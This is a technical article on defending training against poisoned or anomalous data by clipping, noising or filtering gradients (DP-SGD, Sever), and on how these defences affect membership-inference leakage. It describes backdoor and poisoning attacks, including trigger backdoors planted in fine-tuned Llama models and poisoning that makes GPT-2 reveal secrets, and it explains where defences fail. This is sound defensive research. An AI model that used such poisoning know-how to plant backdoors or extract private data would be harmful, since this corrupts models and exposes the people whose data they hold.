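# Filtering anomalous or poisoned batches during training by inspecting gradients: effects on robustness and membership leakage

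## How a training step works and where a gradient filter acts

Gradient filtering is a family of techniques for training machine-learning models on data that nobody has fully checked. A neural network learns through many small corrections to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Every training example contributes to these corrections through a vector called its gradient. A gradient filter measures these vectors and shrinks, discounts or discards the unusual ones. Engineers use filters to limit what an attacker can achieve by adding manipulated examples to the data, and to stop an anomalous batch from ruining a long training run. Because a filter changes which examples the model learns from and how strongly, it can also change what someone can infer about the training data from the finished model.

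### The update and its gradients

Nearly all neural networks train by some version of mini-batch stochastic gradient descent. At each step the training code draws a batch of n examples, z₁ to zₙ, and computes for each one a loss ℓ, a number that is large when the model's output is far from the right answer. The per-example gradient gᵢ is the derivative of that loss with respect to the parameters θ. It points in the direction in which the loss on example i rises fastest, so the code averages the gradients and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

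gᵢ = ∇θ ℓ(θₜ; zᵢ)

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

The average is the batch gradient, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Optimisers such as Adam start from the same average but rescale it before applying it. When a batch is too big for memory, the code splits it into micro-batches, processes them one after another and combines their gradients into one update.

Most filters need only two numbers to describe a gradient. Its norm is its length, which measures how strongly the example pushes the model's parameters. Its cosine similarity to another vector compares their directions, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

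Take a model with only two parameters and a batch of four. Three clean examples have the gradients (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has norm 1, and their average is (0.87, 0). The fourth example is poisoned and has the gradient (−3, 4), with norm 5. Its cosine similarity to the clean average is −0.6, against 1, 0.8 and 0.8 for the clean examples. The average of all four is (−0.1, 1), almost at a right angle to the direction on which the clean examples agree. One example has more or less decided the update. (In a large batch a single example weighs far less.)

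The poisoned gradient stands out on both numbers here, but it does so on the cosine only because the comparison uses the clean average, which a real filter does not have. Against the contaminated average (−0.1, 1), the poisoned gradient scores 0.86, the highest of the four, and the clean gradient (0.8, −0.6) looks like the outlier at −0.68. A filter therefore needs a reference that the poison cannot pull toward itself. One candidate is the coordinate-by-coordinate median, which is (0.8, 0.3) here. The poisoned gradient scores −0.28 against it, and all three clean gradients score above 0.5.

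*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) compared the length and direction of gradients from poisoned and clean examples while training small classifiers on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The poisoned gradients were longer and pointed in different directions. The gap in length widened when a model that had already learned the clean data was retrained, because clean examples then produced small gradients while the model had yet to learn the poisoned ones.

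### Three kinds of poisoning

Indiscriminate poisoning aims to make the model worse overall. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, illustrates it with a simple street-sign classifier. The attacker adds examples that rotate the classifier's decision boundary until it classifies stop signs as speed limit signs. Such an attack has to change the model substantially. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) illustrates the difficulty by asking how an attacker who controls 1% of the training data might raise the test error by 10%.

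In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model get one chosen input wrong while behaving normally on all others. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) uses one such attack, Gradient Matching, as a test. The attacker picks one test image and alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The changes are too slight to notice and the labels stay correct, but the gradients of those 500 images move towards the gradient that the target image would produce under the wrong label. Training on them therefore teaches the model the wrong label for the target image, even though that image is not in the training set.

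A backdoor is a response that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. Hong and colleagues built one by pasting a white square into the top-left corner of 1% of the FashionMNIST training images and labelling those images "coat". *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the attacker needs access to both the training data and the input at the time of use.

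*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* counts backdoors as targeted attacks, while the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) treats them as a separate category. Separating them helps in judging filters, because a visible trigger gives many poisoned examples a common feature and Gradient Matching does not. *Truth Serum* (2022) introduced poisoning aimed at privacy, in which the attacker's examples make the model leak other people's data.

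### Three places to filter

A filter applied before training screens the whole dataset once. It usually compares each example's internal representation in an already trained network with those of other examples, often from the same class, though it can use gradients instead. Yang and colleagues list defences that remove points that lie outside a fixed radius in this space, that are anomalous in the directions along which the data vary most, or whose labels disagree with those of their nearest neighbours. In their view, the weakness of these defences is that they assume poison lies far from clean data. Attackers can place poisoned points close to one another or optimise them to evade the test.

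A filter can also act between epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training data. Yang and colleagues' method pauses training every few epochs, calculates a form of the gradient that takes little compute for every example still in use, and compares it with the others in its class. It permanently removes examples whose gradients have no near neighbours. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) observed in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that all examples have gradients of roughly equal norm in the first iterations, so a very early filter has little basis for telling them apart, while a late one may act after the model has already learned the poison. When training from scratch, Yang and colleagues waited 10 to 30 epochs before the first removal.

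Within a training step, the filter acts on the current batch's gradients before the optimiser uses them. It may compare each gradient with the others in the batch, a record of recent steps, or a fixed number. DP-SGD, a training method that clips every per-example gradient and adds noise to guarantee differential privacy, uses a fixed threshold C and replaces each gradient g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).

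In the two-dimensional example, clipping to a fixed norm of C = 1 turns the poisoned (−3, 4) into (−0.6, 0.8), and the batch average becomes (0.5, 0.2), with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the clean average. This doesn't require identifying the poisoned example. Down-weighting the poisoned example to a tenth of a normal share gives (0.74, 0.13) and a similarity of 0.99. Rejection restores the clean average exactly, but only if the filter rejects the right example. If it judged examples against the contaminated average and rejected (0.8, −0.6) instead, the update would be (−0.4, 1.5), which is worse than with no filter.

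When a filter acts also determines how long its mistakes last. If it removes a legitimate example's influence within one step, the example returns in the next epoch and is measured again. If it deletes the example before training or between epochs, the model learns nothing more from it.

### What per-example gradients cost

Standard training code computes the average gradient over a batch without forming each example's gradient. For one layer and a single input vector, an example's weight gradient is the outer product (the table of all products of entries) of the layer's input and the error signal that comes back to it. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, because training needs only the sum over the batch, the code stacks the inputs and error signals of all examples and computes the sum with a single matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

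Separate gradients for each example would often not fit in memory anyway. In *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024) tested an image model with 86.6 million parameters on a processor with 40 gigabytes of memory. Ordinary training could handle 268 images at once. One gradient for a model of this size takes about 350 megabytes in 32-bit precision, so 268 of them would take about 93 gigabytes. With per-example gradients from Opacus, a widely used library for private training, the limit fell to 35 images, and the backward pass took 681 milliseconds instead of 164 at equal batch sizes. Across a range of model sizes, training was 2.6 to 3.2 times slower for vision transformers and 4 to 8 times slower for ResNets, an older design.

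A filter that needs only gradient norms can do much better. Goodfellow (2015) pointed out in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations* that the squared norm of an outer product equals the product of the two vectors' squared norms, and an ordinary backward pass already computes both vectors. To clip, the code then multiplies each example's loss by min(C/‖gᵢ‖, 1) and runs a second backward pass. With this method, called ghost clipping, Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues raised the limit back to 257 images.

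Gradient norms for individual examples are harder to compute for text. An example with T tokens contributes T outer products to each layer's gradient, and computing the norm of their sum requires comparing every token with every other, so memory grows with T². In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026) replace the exact norm with a random estimate. They report saving up to 40% of the memory and half the computation for the largest linear layer of a one-billion-parameter language model.

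These methods give only the lengths of gradients, so a filter that compares directions needs more information. If it must score the examples before it assembles the update, the two obvious implementations are inefficient. Hu and colleagues note that a second pass roughly duplicates the backward computation, while keeping all intermediate results for reuse takes too much memory in a large language model.

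Better engineering has narrowed the speed gap, at least for small models. In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) report that private training with their library, which clips each example's gradient, ran at 62 to 75% of the speed of ordinary training for transformers and 41 to 50% for convolutional networks. The largest of these models had about 100 million parameters, and the tests ran on a single consumer graphics card. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) does not aim for privacy and adds no noise. It reports that per-example clipping was about 1.3 times slower than clipping the batch gradient, even with ghost clipping, and identifies this slowdown as the method's main drawback.

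The substitute for per-example gradient norms that takes the least computation uses only the last layer. Katharopoulos and Fleuret derived an upper bound on the full gradient norm that is a constant times the norm of the loss gradient at the last layer's outputs. They argue that this term captures most of the variation between examples, because modern initialisation and normalisation even out the activations in the layers below. Computing it takes little more work than computing the loss and is over ten times faster than computing true per-example norms. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, this gradient is the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, so it cannot distinguish two examples with the same label and the same predicted probabilities, however different their inputs are.

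Language model researchers use the shortcut too. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) runs backpropagation through the last layer alone, and *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) uses the last layer of LoRA parameters, which are small trainable matrices added to a frozen model. The last layer may not be the right one for text, however. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that later layers overstate how much single examples matter, because large contributions from different examples cancel out there, and recommends the word-embedding layer at the bottom of the network.

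### Scoring a filter

Suppose a dataset of 50,000 examples contains 500 poisoned ones, and a filter flags 450 of these together with 495 clean examples.

- Recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags: 450/500, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that it flags: 495/49,500, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned: 450/945, or 48%.
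- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R), here 0.62.

A false positive rate of 1% sounds harmless, yet more than half of what this filter flags is good data.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. What counts as an attempt depends on the attack. For Gradient Matching, Yang and colleagues trained on 100 poisoned datasets with one target image each, so a rate of 45% means that about 45 of those targets received the attacker's label. For a backdoor, they measured the rate across 1,000 test images that carried the trigger. High recall does not guarantee a low success rate. In training from scratch, the smallest set of poisoned examples they found to be enough for the attack to succeed was 8% of the 500, or 40 examples, and a filter with 92% recall could in principle miss exactly those.

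### Measuring membership leakage

A membership inference attack decides whether a given example was in a model's training data. If the data come from patients with a certain illness, the answer alone discloses a diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) define the attack in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* as a game. Someone trains a model on a random dataset, flips a fair coin, and hands the attacker either a member of that dataset or a fresh example from the same source. The attacker sees the model and guesses which it was. The attacker's advantage is

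advantage = 2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1 = true positive rate − false positive rate

where the true positive rate is recall over members and the false positive rate is the share of non-members whom the attacker wrongly calls members. Blind guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack 1.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that advantage is a misleading measure of privacy because it is an average. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have an advantage of 0.001, but only the first can harm anyone. The paper therefore recommends measuring the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. On its CIFAR-10 model, a simple attack that calls every low-loss example a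 member was right 60% of the time but found no members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is also more informative than advantage for gradient filters, because they reject a small number of unusual examples and an average over the whole dataset would hide any change in those examples' exposure.

An attack's true positive rate at a low false positive rate does not account for how rare members are. The *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that members are usually a small part of the population from which an attacker must pick them. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member, an attack with a true positive rate of 10% at a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 100 members and 999 non-members among a million candidates.

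## Limiting the size of each gradient

Clipping is the simplest filter inside a training step. It scales any gradient longer than a threshold C down to length C, keeping its direction, and leaves other gradients unchanged. This doesn't require comparing examples with each other.

Take a batch of 100 in which 99 gradients have norm 1 and one has norm 20. If the 99 all point the same way and the long one is at right angles to them, the average is (0.99, 0.20), about 11 degrees off the clean direction. With C = 2 the long gradient shrinks to a tenth of its length, the others stay as they are, and the average becomes (0.99, 0.02), about 1 degree off. Real gradients agree much less than this. If the 99 pointed in random directions, their sum would be only about √99, or 10, long, and the single long gradient would outweigh all the others together by two to one. After clipping it would contribute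 a fifth as much as they do. (Clipping the batch average to norm 2 would change nothing in either case, because the average is already shorter than that.)

If ten poisoned gradients of norm 2 replaced the long gradient and all pointed the same way, their sum would have norm 20, the same as the long gradient before clipping. Clipping would not shrink them, because none exceeds the threshold. This difference between one large gradient and many small, aligned ones explains most of the experimental results on clipping.

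### DP-SGD and its guarantee

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the standard form of DP-SGD. Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from the N training examples, including each one independently with probability L/N, so that the sample contains L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the sample.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C.
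4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add to every coordinate of the sum a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
6. Divide by L and move the parameters in the opposite direction, as in ordinary gradient descent.

Step 3 ensures that adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide the change. Without this step, a gradient could be arbitrarily long, and no fixed amount of noise could hide an example. C is hard to choose because a small value discards information in the gradients, while a large one requires more noise.

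The noise is substantial. With L = 100, C = 2 and σ = 1, it has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate of the average. In a model with a million parameters, the whole noise vector has a length of about 20, while the average of the 99 clean gradients has a length of at most about 1. Training still works, though less well than without noise, because the noise points in a different direction at each step and largely cancels, whereas the clean gradients keep pointing in similar directions.

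The guarantee concerns two datasets d and d′ that differ in a single example. Training, M, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible resulting models,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that one example can hardly change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Abadi and colleagues work through a case with a sampling rate of 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, or 100 passes through the data. Their method of adding up the privacy loss over the steps gives ε ≈ 1.26, so one example can make an outcome at most about 3.5 times as likely, ignoring δ. The best earlier method gives an ε of 9.34 for the same training run, which corresponds to a factor of more than 11,000. Each ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the true leakage may be lower.

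The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the finished parameters and controls all the other training data. But ε applies to a single example, and for a group of k examples it grows to kε.

The definition of differential privacy applies equally to honest and malicious examples, so it also limits what a poisoned example can achieve. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (Razmi, Lou and Xiong, 2023) summarises a bound that Ma and colleagues proved. Let J be the attacker's expected cost, a positive number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. With k poisoned examples, the attacker cannot push J below e^(−kε) times its value on clean data. At ε = 1.26, one poisoned example can reduce J to no less than 28% of that value. Ten could in principle reduce it to 0.0003%, so the bound then gives practically no protection.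 Razmi and colleagues call the bound loose.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) derives formal robustness guarantees that cover both the poisoned training data and the altered input at the time of use. Its models are image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 with C = 1 and σ = 3. According to the paper, provable robustness may reduce accuracy and require more computation.

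### Tests against poisoned images and purchase records

Hong and colleagues used DP-SGD as a defense against poisoning. They did not use its privacy accounting and often added too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. They wanted to shorten long gradients and add noise to their directions, because they had found on FashionMNIST that poisoned gradients differed from clean ones in both magnitude and direction.

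Those measurements covered two kinds of poison. The first consisted of 100 pictures of dresses overlaid with pictures of coats, still labelled "dress" and added to 10,800 clean images. The average poisoned gradient had a negative cosine similarity to the average clean one, so the poison partly undid what the model learned from the clean data. The difference between poisoned and clean gradients was unsteady when the overlay was faint, but clear and stable when it was strong.

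The second kind was the white-square backdoor. When they retrained a model on it, the poisoned gradients were much longer than the clean ones in the early epochs. The difference then faded, and by the end both the ratio of the norms and the cosine similarity had moved towards zero. The model had learned the square as a new feature that hardly conflicted with the old ones. A filter that looks for unusual gradients therefore has limited time to detect a backdoor.

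The metric for indiscriminate attacks was the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost to poisoning divided by the accuracy of a model trained on clean data. The model was a linear classifier that separated dresses from coats. The harshest setting had 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones.

With random label flipping, clipping gradients at 4.0 cut the drop from 0.028 to 0.011. This is an improvement, but the attack did little damage even without clipping. Adding noise as well made the result worse than clipping alone.

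The second attack, by Steinhardt and colleagues, was much stronger and caused a drop of 0.178 in the undefended model. Clipping between 4.0 and 8.0 did not help, clipping at 2.0 raised the drop to 0.217, and noise made no difference. Consistent with this, clipping at 4.0 lowered the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient norms from 2.5 to 2.2 under label flipping, but raised it from 2.5 to 3.6 under the stronger attack.

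To find out why, Hong and colleagues examined the 4,320 poison examples. Of these, 3,970 were copies of a single coat image, and the other 350 were dress images of two types. The classifier fitted these few points first and based its decision boundary on them, so the clean data could then adjust it only slightly. During training, it gave more than 90% of the poison the attacker's labels but classified less than 80% of the clean data correctly. Under label flipping, it learned mainly from the clean majority and reproduced fewer than 30% of the false labels.

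This is the case of the ten aligned gradients on a larger scale. Thousands of identical examples produce thousands of identical gradients, and limiting each one barely affects their sum. A lower limit also shortens clean gradients, which may be why clipping at 2.0 backfired. The paper calls the attack unrealistic, and a simple search for duplicate images would probably have removed most of the poison.

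Clipping worked best against a single poisoned example. Hong and colleagues tested it with an attack by Shafahi and colleagues, in which the attacker knows the model and slightly changes a correctly labelled image until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of a target image. They trained a model on clean data, retrained it with the poison included, and counted how many of up to 100 targets it misclassified.

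On Purchase-100, a set of customers' shopping records, clipping gradients at 0.1 reduced the attack success rate from 47% to 9%. On FashionMNIST, clipping at 1.0 reduced the rate to 1.3%, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.04. On CIFAR-10, clipping at 0.1 reduced the rate from 50% to 21%, but the model lost almost half its accuracy. Adding moderate noise helped in this setting. With σ = 0.8 and C = 2.0, no attack on FashionMNIST succeeded. On CIFAR-10, a noise level of 0.4 kept the success rate at 21% while the relative accuracy drop fell from 0.48 to 0.15, which is odd because noise normally reduces accuracy.

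Clipping does not stop an attacker who can add several poisoned examples. On Purchase-100, the attack's success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping norm tested, although the attacker needed an average of 5.4 examples at C = 0.1, compared with 1.1 at C = 8.0. Adding enough noise stopped the attack but made the model useless. The attack's success rate fell to 7% on the linear model, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.75, and to zero on a small neural network, with a drop of 0.61.

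Hong and colleagues attribute the loss to DP-SGD adding the same amount of noise throughout training, even though the gradients become smaller as the model learns. They suggest adjusting the noise to the average gradient norm of the previous epoch, which would remove the privacy guarantee.

Their tests of DP-SGD did not include the backdoor, but Razmi and colleagues tested one. They added a 4 × 4 pixel trigger to half the images of one class and relabelled those images as another class. On CIFAR-10 they trained only the last layer of an existing network. Without a defence, the network reached 91% accuracy, and the trigger worked on 98% of the test images. When they fixed C at 1.2 and raised the noise, the attack success rate and the accuracy fell together. The amount of accuracy lost to the protection depended heavily on the optimiser.

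Jagielski and Oprea argued that differential privacy itself is no defence against poisoning and that the robustness of DP-SGD may come from settings other than the noise. Razmi and colleagues found that the noise contributes, but that other settings can matter a great deal. The results of Hong and colleagues fit the objection fairly well, since clipping alone produced most of the effect they observed, with a tolerable loss of accuracy.

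### Why clipping does not cure wrong labels

Random labelling errors are a milder problem than poisoning because nobody chose them to do damage, but Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* that clipping gives no general protection even against these errors.

The argument starts from a binary linear classifier trained on one example at a time. Let p be the probability the model assigns to the example's label. The usual loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to the model's score has magnitude 1 − p. If p is close to 0, this magnitude is therefore close to 1.

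If all inputs have the same length, clipping the gradient amounts to capping this derivative, say at 0.5. This is equivalent to training on a "Huberised" loss, which follows the original curve until its slope reaches 0.5 and then continues as a straight line. The slope stays at 0.5 however strongly the model disagrees with the label, so a wrong label keeps influencing the model throughout training. Menon and colleagues show that for every threshold, there is a data distribution that a straight line separates perfectly, but after random label flips, the linear classifier that minimises this loss does no better than guessing.

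The variant that does offer protection caps only part of the derivative. By the chain rule, the derivative, 1 − p, is the product of 1/p, which comes from the logarithm, and p(1 − p), which comes from converting the score into a probability. Menon and colleagues cap the first factor at τ and leave the second alone. The derivative is unchanged while p is above 1/τ. Below that, it is τ · p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does.

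Suppose p = 0.001. The ordinary loss gives a derivative of 0.999, clipping at 0.5 gives 0.5, and the variant with τ = 10 gives 0.01. Under this variant, the best model for the clean data provably stays within a fixed distance, measured in loss, of the best model for the mislabelled data.

They then trained neural networks on images after replacing a share of the labels at random. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent.

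| Dataset | Share of labels corrupted | Usual loss | Usual loss with clipping | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| MNIST | 60% | 91.1 | 88.9 | 97.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 66.6 | 28.8 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 11.4 | 9.0 | 18.5 |

The comparison somewhat disadvantages clipping. It used a single low clipping threshold of 0.1, which ruined training on CIFAR-100 even with clean labels, whereas the variant used the better of two τ values on validation data. The experiments also clipped the gradient of the whole batch, although the proof deals with single examples. The proof describes a worst case, and Menon and colleagues say that real data and nonlinear models are unlikely to fail so badly. It is therefore consistent with the benefit that clipping brought against label flipping on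 FashionMNIST, though clipping can't be relied on to help.

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) limits the size of the model's output scores instead of its gradients, and reports better results than gradient clipping when some training labels are wrong.

Clipping limits the influence of every example in the same way, whereas the variant removes nearly all the influence of examples whose labels contradict the model's predictions, in effect treating those labels as suspect. As a result, it also suppresses correctly labelled examples when the model gives their labels a very low probability.

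### Language models

Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report the most encouraging result for language models in *Amulet*, a software library for testing how a defence against one risk affects others. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to judge whether film reviews are positive, and planted a backdoor with a trigger inserted into the text. With 67 poisoned records, DP-SGD reduced the attack success rate from 98.9% to 2.0% at ε = 1 and to 3.6% at ε = 8. Accuracy fell by less than eight percentage points at ε = 1. With 673 poisoned records, the attack still succeeded in 50.2% of cases at ε = 1 and 54.7% at ε = 8.

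The formal guarantee cannot explain the good result. For a group of 67 examples at ε = 1, it allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of up to e⁶⁷, which is too large to be a useful limit. The results were also similar at ε = 1 and ε = 8, although ε = 8 needs far less noise. This suggests that the clipping, or the slower learning that comes with DP-SGD, mattered more than the exact amount of noise. A run with clipping and no noise would test this. The outcome with ten times as much poison matches what Hong and colleagues found on much smaller models, where an attacker could overcome the defense by adding more examples.

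The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on 5,000 mathematics problems using DP-SGD with ε between 4 and 16, and accuracy on the test problems fell by 67% to 91%. The paper studied a different threat, in which the publisher of a base model plants a backdoor to extract the data that others later use for fine-tuning, and DP-SGD did suppress the extraction. Dataset size may explain part of the difference in accuracy loss between tasks. According to Abadi and colleagues, the noise needed for a given ε grows in proportion to the sampling rate, so a small dataset needs more noise at the same batch size. Solving a mathematics problem also takes many correct steps, while classifying a film review only requires choosing between two labels.

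*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that poisons a language model so that it reveals secrets from its training data, such as credit card numbers. On GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), the attack raised the average probability that the model completes a secret correctly from 0.07 to 0.92. DP-SGD with common settings did not stop the attack, and adding enough noise to stop it made the model unusable.

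*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) tested clipping in federated learning, where many participants train on their own data and send their parameter changes to a central server, which in this case is the attacker. Each participant clipped its whole update and added slight noise, which made the model worse and left the attack success rate high. This result provides little evidence about clipping the gradients of single examples, and the paper presents the setting as light perturbation rather than a practical privacy defence.

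### Clipping compared with rejection

The main argument for clipping is that it doesn't require deciding which examples are malicious. Poison can distort the reference that a rejecting filter relies on, as it did in the two-parameter model, but clipping compares each gradient's length only with C. An attacker therefore can't make it discard clean data. Its mistakes are also smaller, because a legitimate example with an unusually long gradient still pushes the model in its own direction, with strength C, each time it is used.

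Clipping makes mistakes more often than filtering does. Hong and colleagues set most of their clipping norms near the median size of the parameter updates, as Abadi and colleagues recommended. Clipping at the median gradient norm shortens half of all gradients, and nearly all of these come from clean examples. This mostly reduces the influence of examples that the model has not yet learned, including rare ones.

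The other weakness is that clipping doesn't change a gradient's direction. Gradient Matching, the targeted attack that spreads slight changes over 500 images, relies on many gradients pointing in a similar direction, and none of them has to be large. Lowering the threshold C weakens each poisoned example but also shrinks the clean gradients. Once C is below the norm of every gradient in the batch, all the clipped gradients have the same norm, and lowering C further has the same effect as lowering the learning rate. At that point, the poison's influence depends on its share of the batch and on how closely its gradients align with one another.

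## Removing outliers along the main direction of gradient variation

Clipping does little against many gradients of ordinary length that point in the same direction, but a filter can look for this shared direction. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) finds the direction in which the gradients of the whole training set vary most and removes the examples whose gradients lie far out along it.

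### How Sever works

Sever treats the existing training method as a black box and runs it in rounds:

1. Train the model on the current data until it is close to an optimum, where small changes to the parameters no longer reduce the average loss by much.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of every training example at these parameters, and subtract the average gradient ḡ from each.
3. Stack the centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction of unit length along which the squared projections of the rows add up to the largest total.
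4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((gᵢ − ḡ) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores.
6. Retrain on the rest and repeat.

Diakonikolas and colleagues use two versions of step 5. In the version they analyse mathematically, the filter stops if the average score is below a limit. Otherwise, it draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every example whose score reaches it. In their experiments, they instead removed a fixed share of the examples in each round, for a fixed number of rounds.

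In a hypothetical set of ten examples with two-dimensional gradients, eight are clean, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two are outliers at (6, 0). The average gradient is (1.2, 0). After centring, the squared projections add up to 61.6 on the first axis and 4 on the second, so the top direction is the first axis. The last column gives the chance that a random threshold removes the example.

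| Gradient | Number of examples | Centred gradient | Score | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.2% |
| (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 4 | (−1.2, 1) or (−1.2, −1) | 1.44 | 6% |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | (−2.2, 0) | 4.84 | 21% |
| (6, 0) | 2 | (4.8, 0) | 23.04 | 100% |

The random threshold always removes both outliers and, on average, 0.67 clean examples. The clean examples at (−1, 0) are the most likely to be removed, because the outliers have pulled the average away from them. If the filter removes only the two outliers, the average returns to (0, 0) and the squared projections add up to 4 along each axis, so no direction stands out any more and no score exceeds 1.

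(Some filters for language-model data apply singular values differently, computing the spectral entropy of a single example's gradient.)

### Why a damaging attack stands out

At the end of training, the average gradient over all the data is about zero, because otherwise the model could still improve. (A penalty on large parameters shifts this average, which is one reason to centre the gradients.) Suppose that a share ε of the data is poisoned and that the clean examples have the average gradient a. For the total to cancel, the poisoned examples must have the average gradient

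−a · (1 − ε) / ε

An attacker who poisons 1% of the data can hold the model at a point that the clean data would move it away from only if the average poisoned gradient is 99 times as long as the average clean gradient and points the opposite way. The poisoned gradients must therefore be long and agree in direction, because long gradients that pointed in different directions would cancel one another.

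This agreement produces a large singular value. Along the direction of a, the average squared projection is at least ‖a‖² · (1 − ε)/ε, or 99‖a‖² at 1% poison, so even a small pull on the model causes a lot of variation. If the average squared projection is at most V in every direction, then ‖a‖ is at most √(Vε/(1 − ε)), or about a tenth of √V at 1% poison. An attacker can avoid detection by keeping the variation low, but the poison then has little effect on the average.

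Gradient length is a much weaker signal when the model has many parameters. Suppose clean gradients have 10,000 independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their length is then close to 100. An attacker who controls 1% of the data can shift the average by 1 by giving every poisoned gradient a length of 100 in the same direction. No threshold on length separates the two groups, but along the shared direction the poisoned examples score about 9,800 and the clean ones about 2 on average. This requires a dataset large enough that clean gradients do not line up by chance. With d parameters and a poisoned share ε, the same attack can shift the average by ε√d, which grows with the size of the model. As Diakonikolas and colleagues note, simple outlier removal can therefore tolerate only a share of poison on the order of 1/√d.

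### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sever's guarantee allows for a strong attacker, who inspects the clean sample and then replaces any share ε of it with arbitrary examples. It makes two assumptions about the good examples, which form at least a share 1 − ε of the data. Both must hold at every parameter setting the training method could reach:

- The variance of their gradients is at most σ² in every direction.
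- Their average gradient is within σ√ε of the average over the whole population from which the clean data come.

If both hold, then with probability at least 9/10, Sever ends at parameters where the gradient of the population's average loss has length at most γ + O(σ√ε). Here γ is the tolerance of the training method, and O(·) hides a constant factor. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. Quadrupling the amount of poison doubles the σ√ε term. For a convex loss, which has no local minima above the global minimum, a small gradient also means that the loss is close to its lowest possible value.

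Sever can discard a fair number of clean examples without violating its guarantee. The proof shows that each pass of the random filter removes, on average, at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. It allows the filter to remove up to 11εn of the n examples in total, so with 1% poison, the filter could discard clean examples amounting to as much as a tenth of the dataset. The proof also requires at least two thirds of the data to remain, which limits ε to about 3%.

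Diakonikolas and colleagues present Sever as suitable for neural networks, and their theorem covers non-convex losses, but its guarantee is much weaker for them. A small gradient then shows only that the model is near some stationary point, which may be a poor one. A backdoored network may also satisfy the guarantee. If it classifies clean data as well as a network trained without poison, the average clean gradient a is close to zero, and the poison no longer has to counteract it. Sever measures gradients only at the end of training, when a network that has fitted the poison produces small gradients for it. The white-square backdoor of Hong and colleagues also no longer stood out by that stage.

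The assumptions are also hard to meet. The proof uses a number of examples that grows at least in proportion to d/ε to ensure that they hold with high probability. For a network with 86.6 million parameters (d) and 1% poison (ε), this is more than eight billion examples, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Smaller datasets may still satisfy the assumptions, but this isn't guaranteed.

Diakonikolas and colleagues themselves identify a more practical weakness. Sever relies on clean gradients not varying too much in any direction, but real data often have a few directions of very large variation. The filter may then remove clean examples along those directions or, if the user raises the limit to protect them, miss poisoned examples among them.

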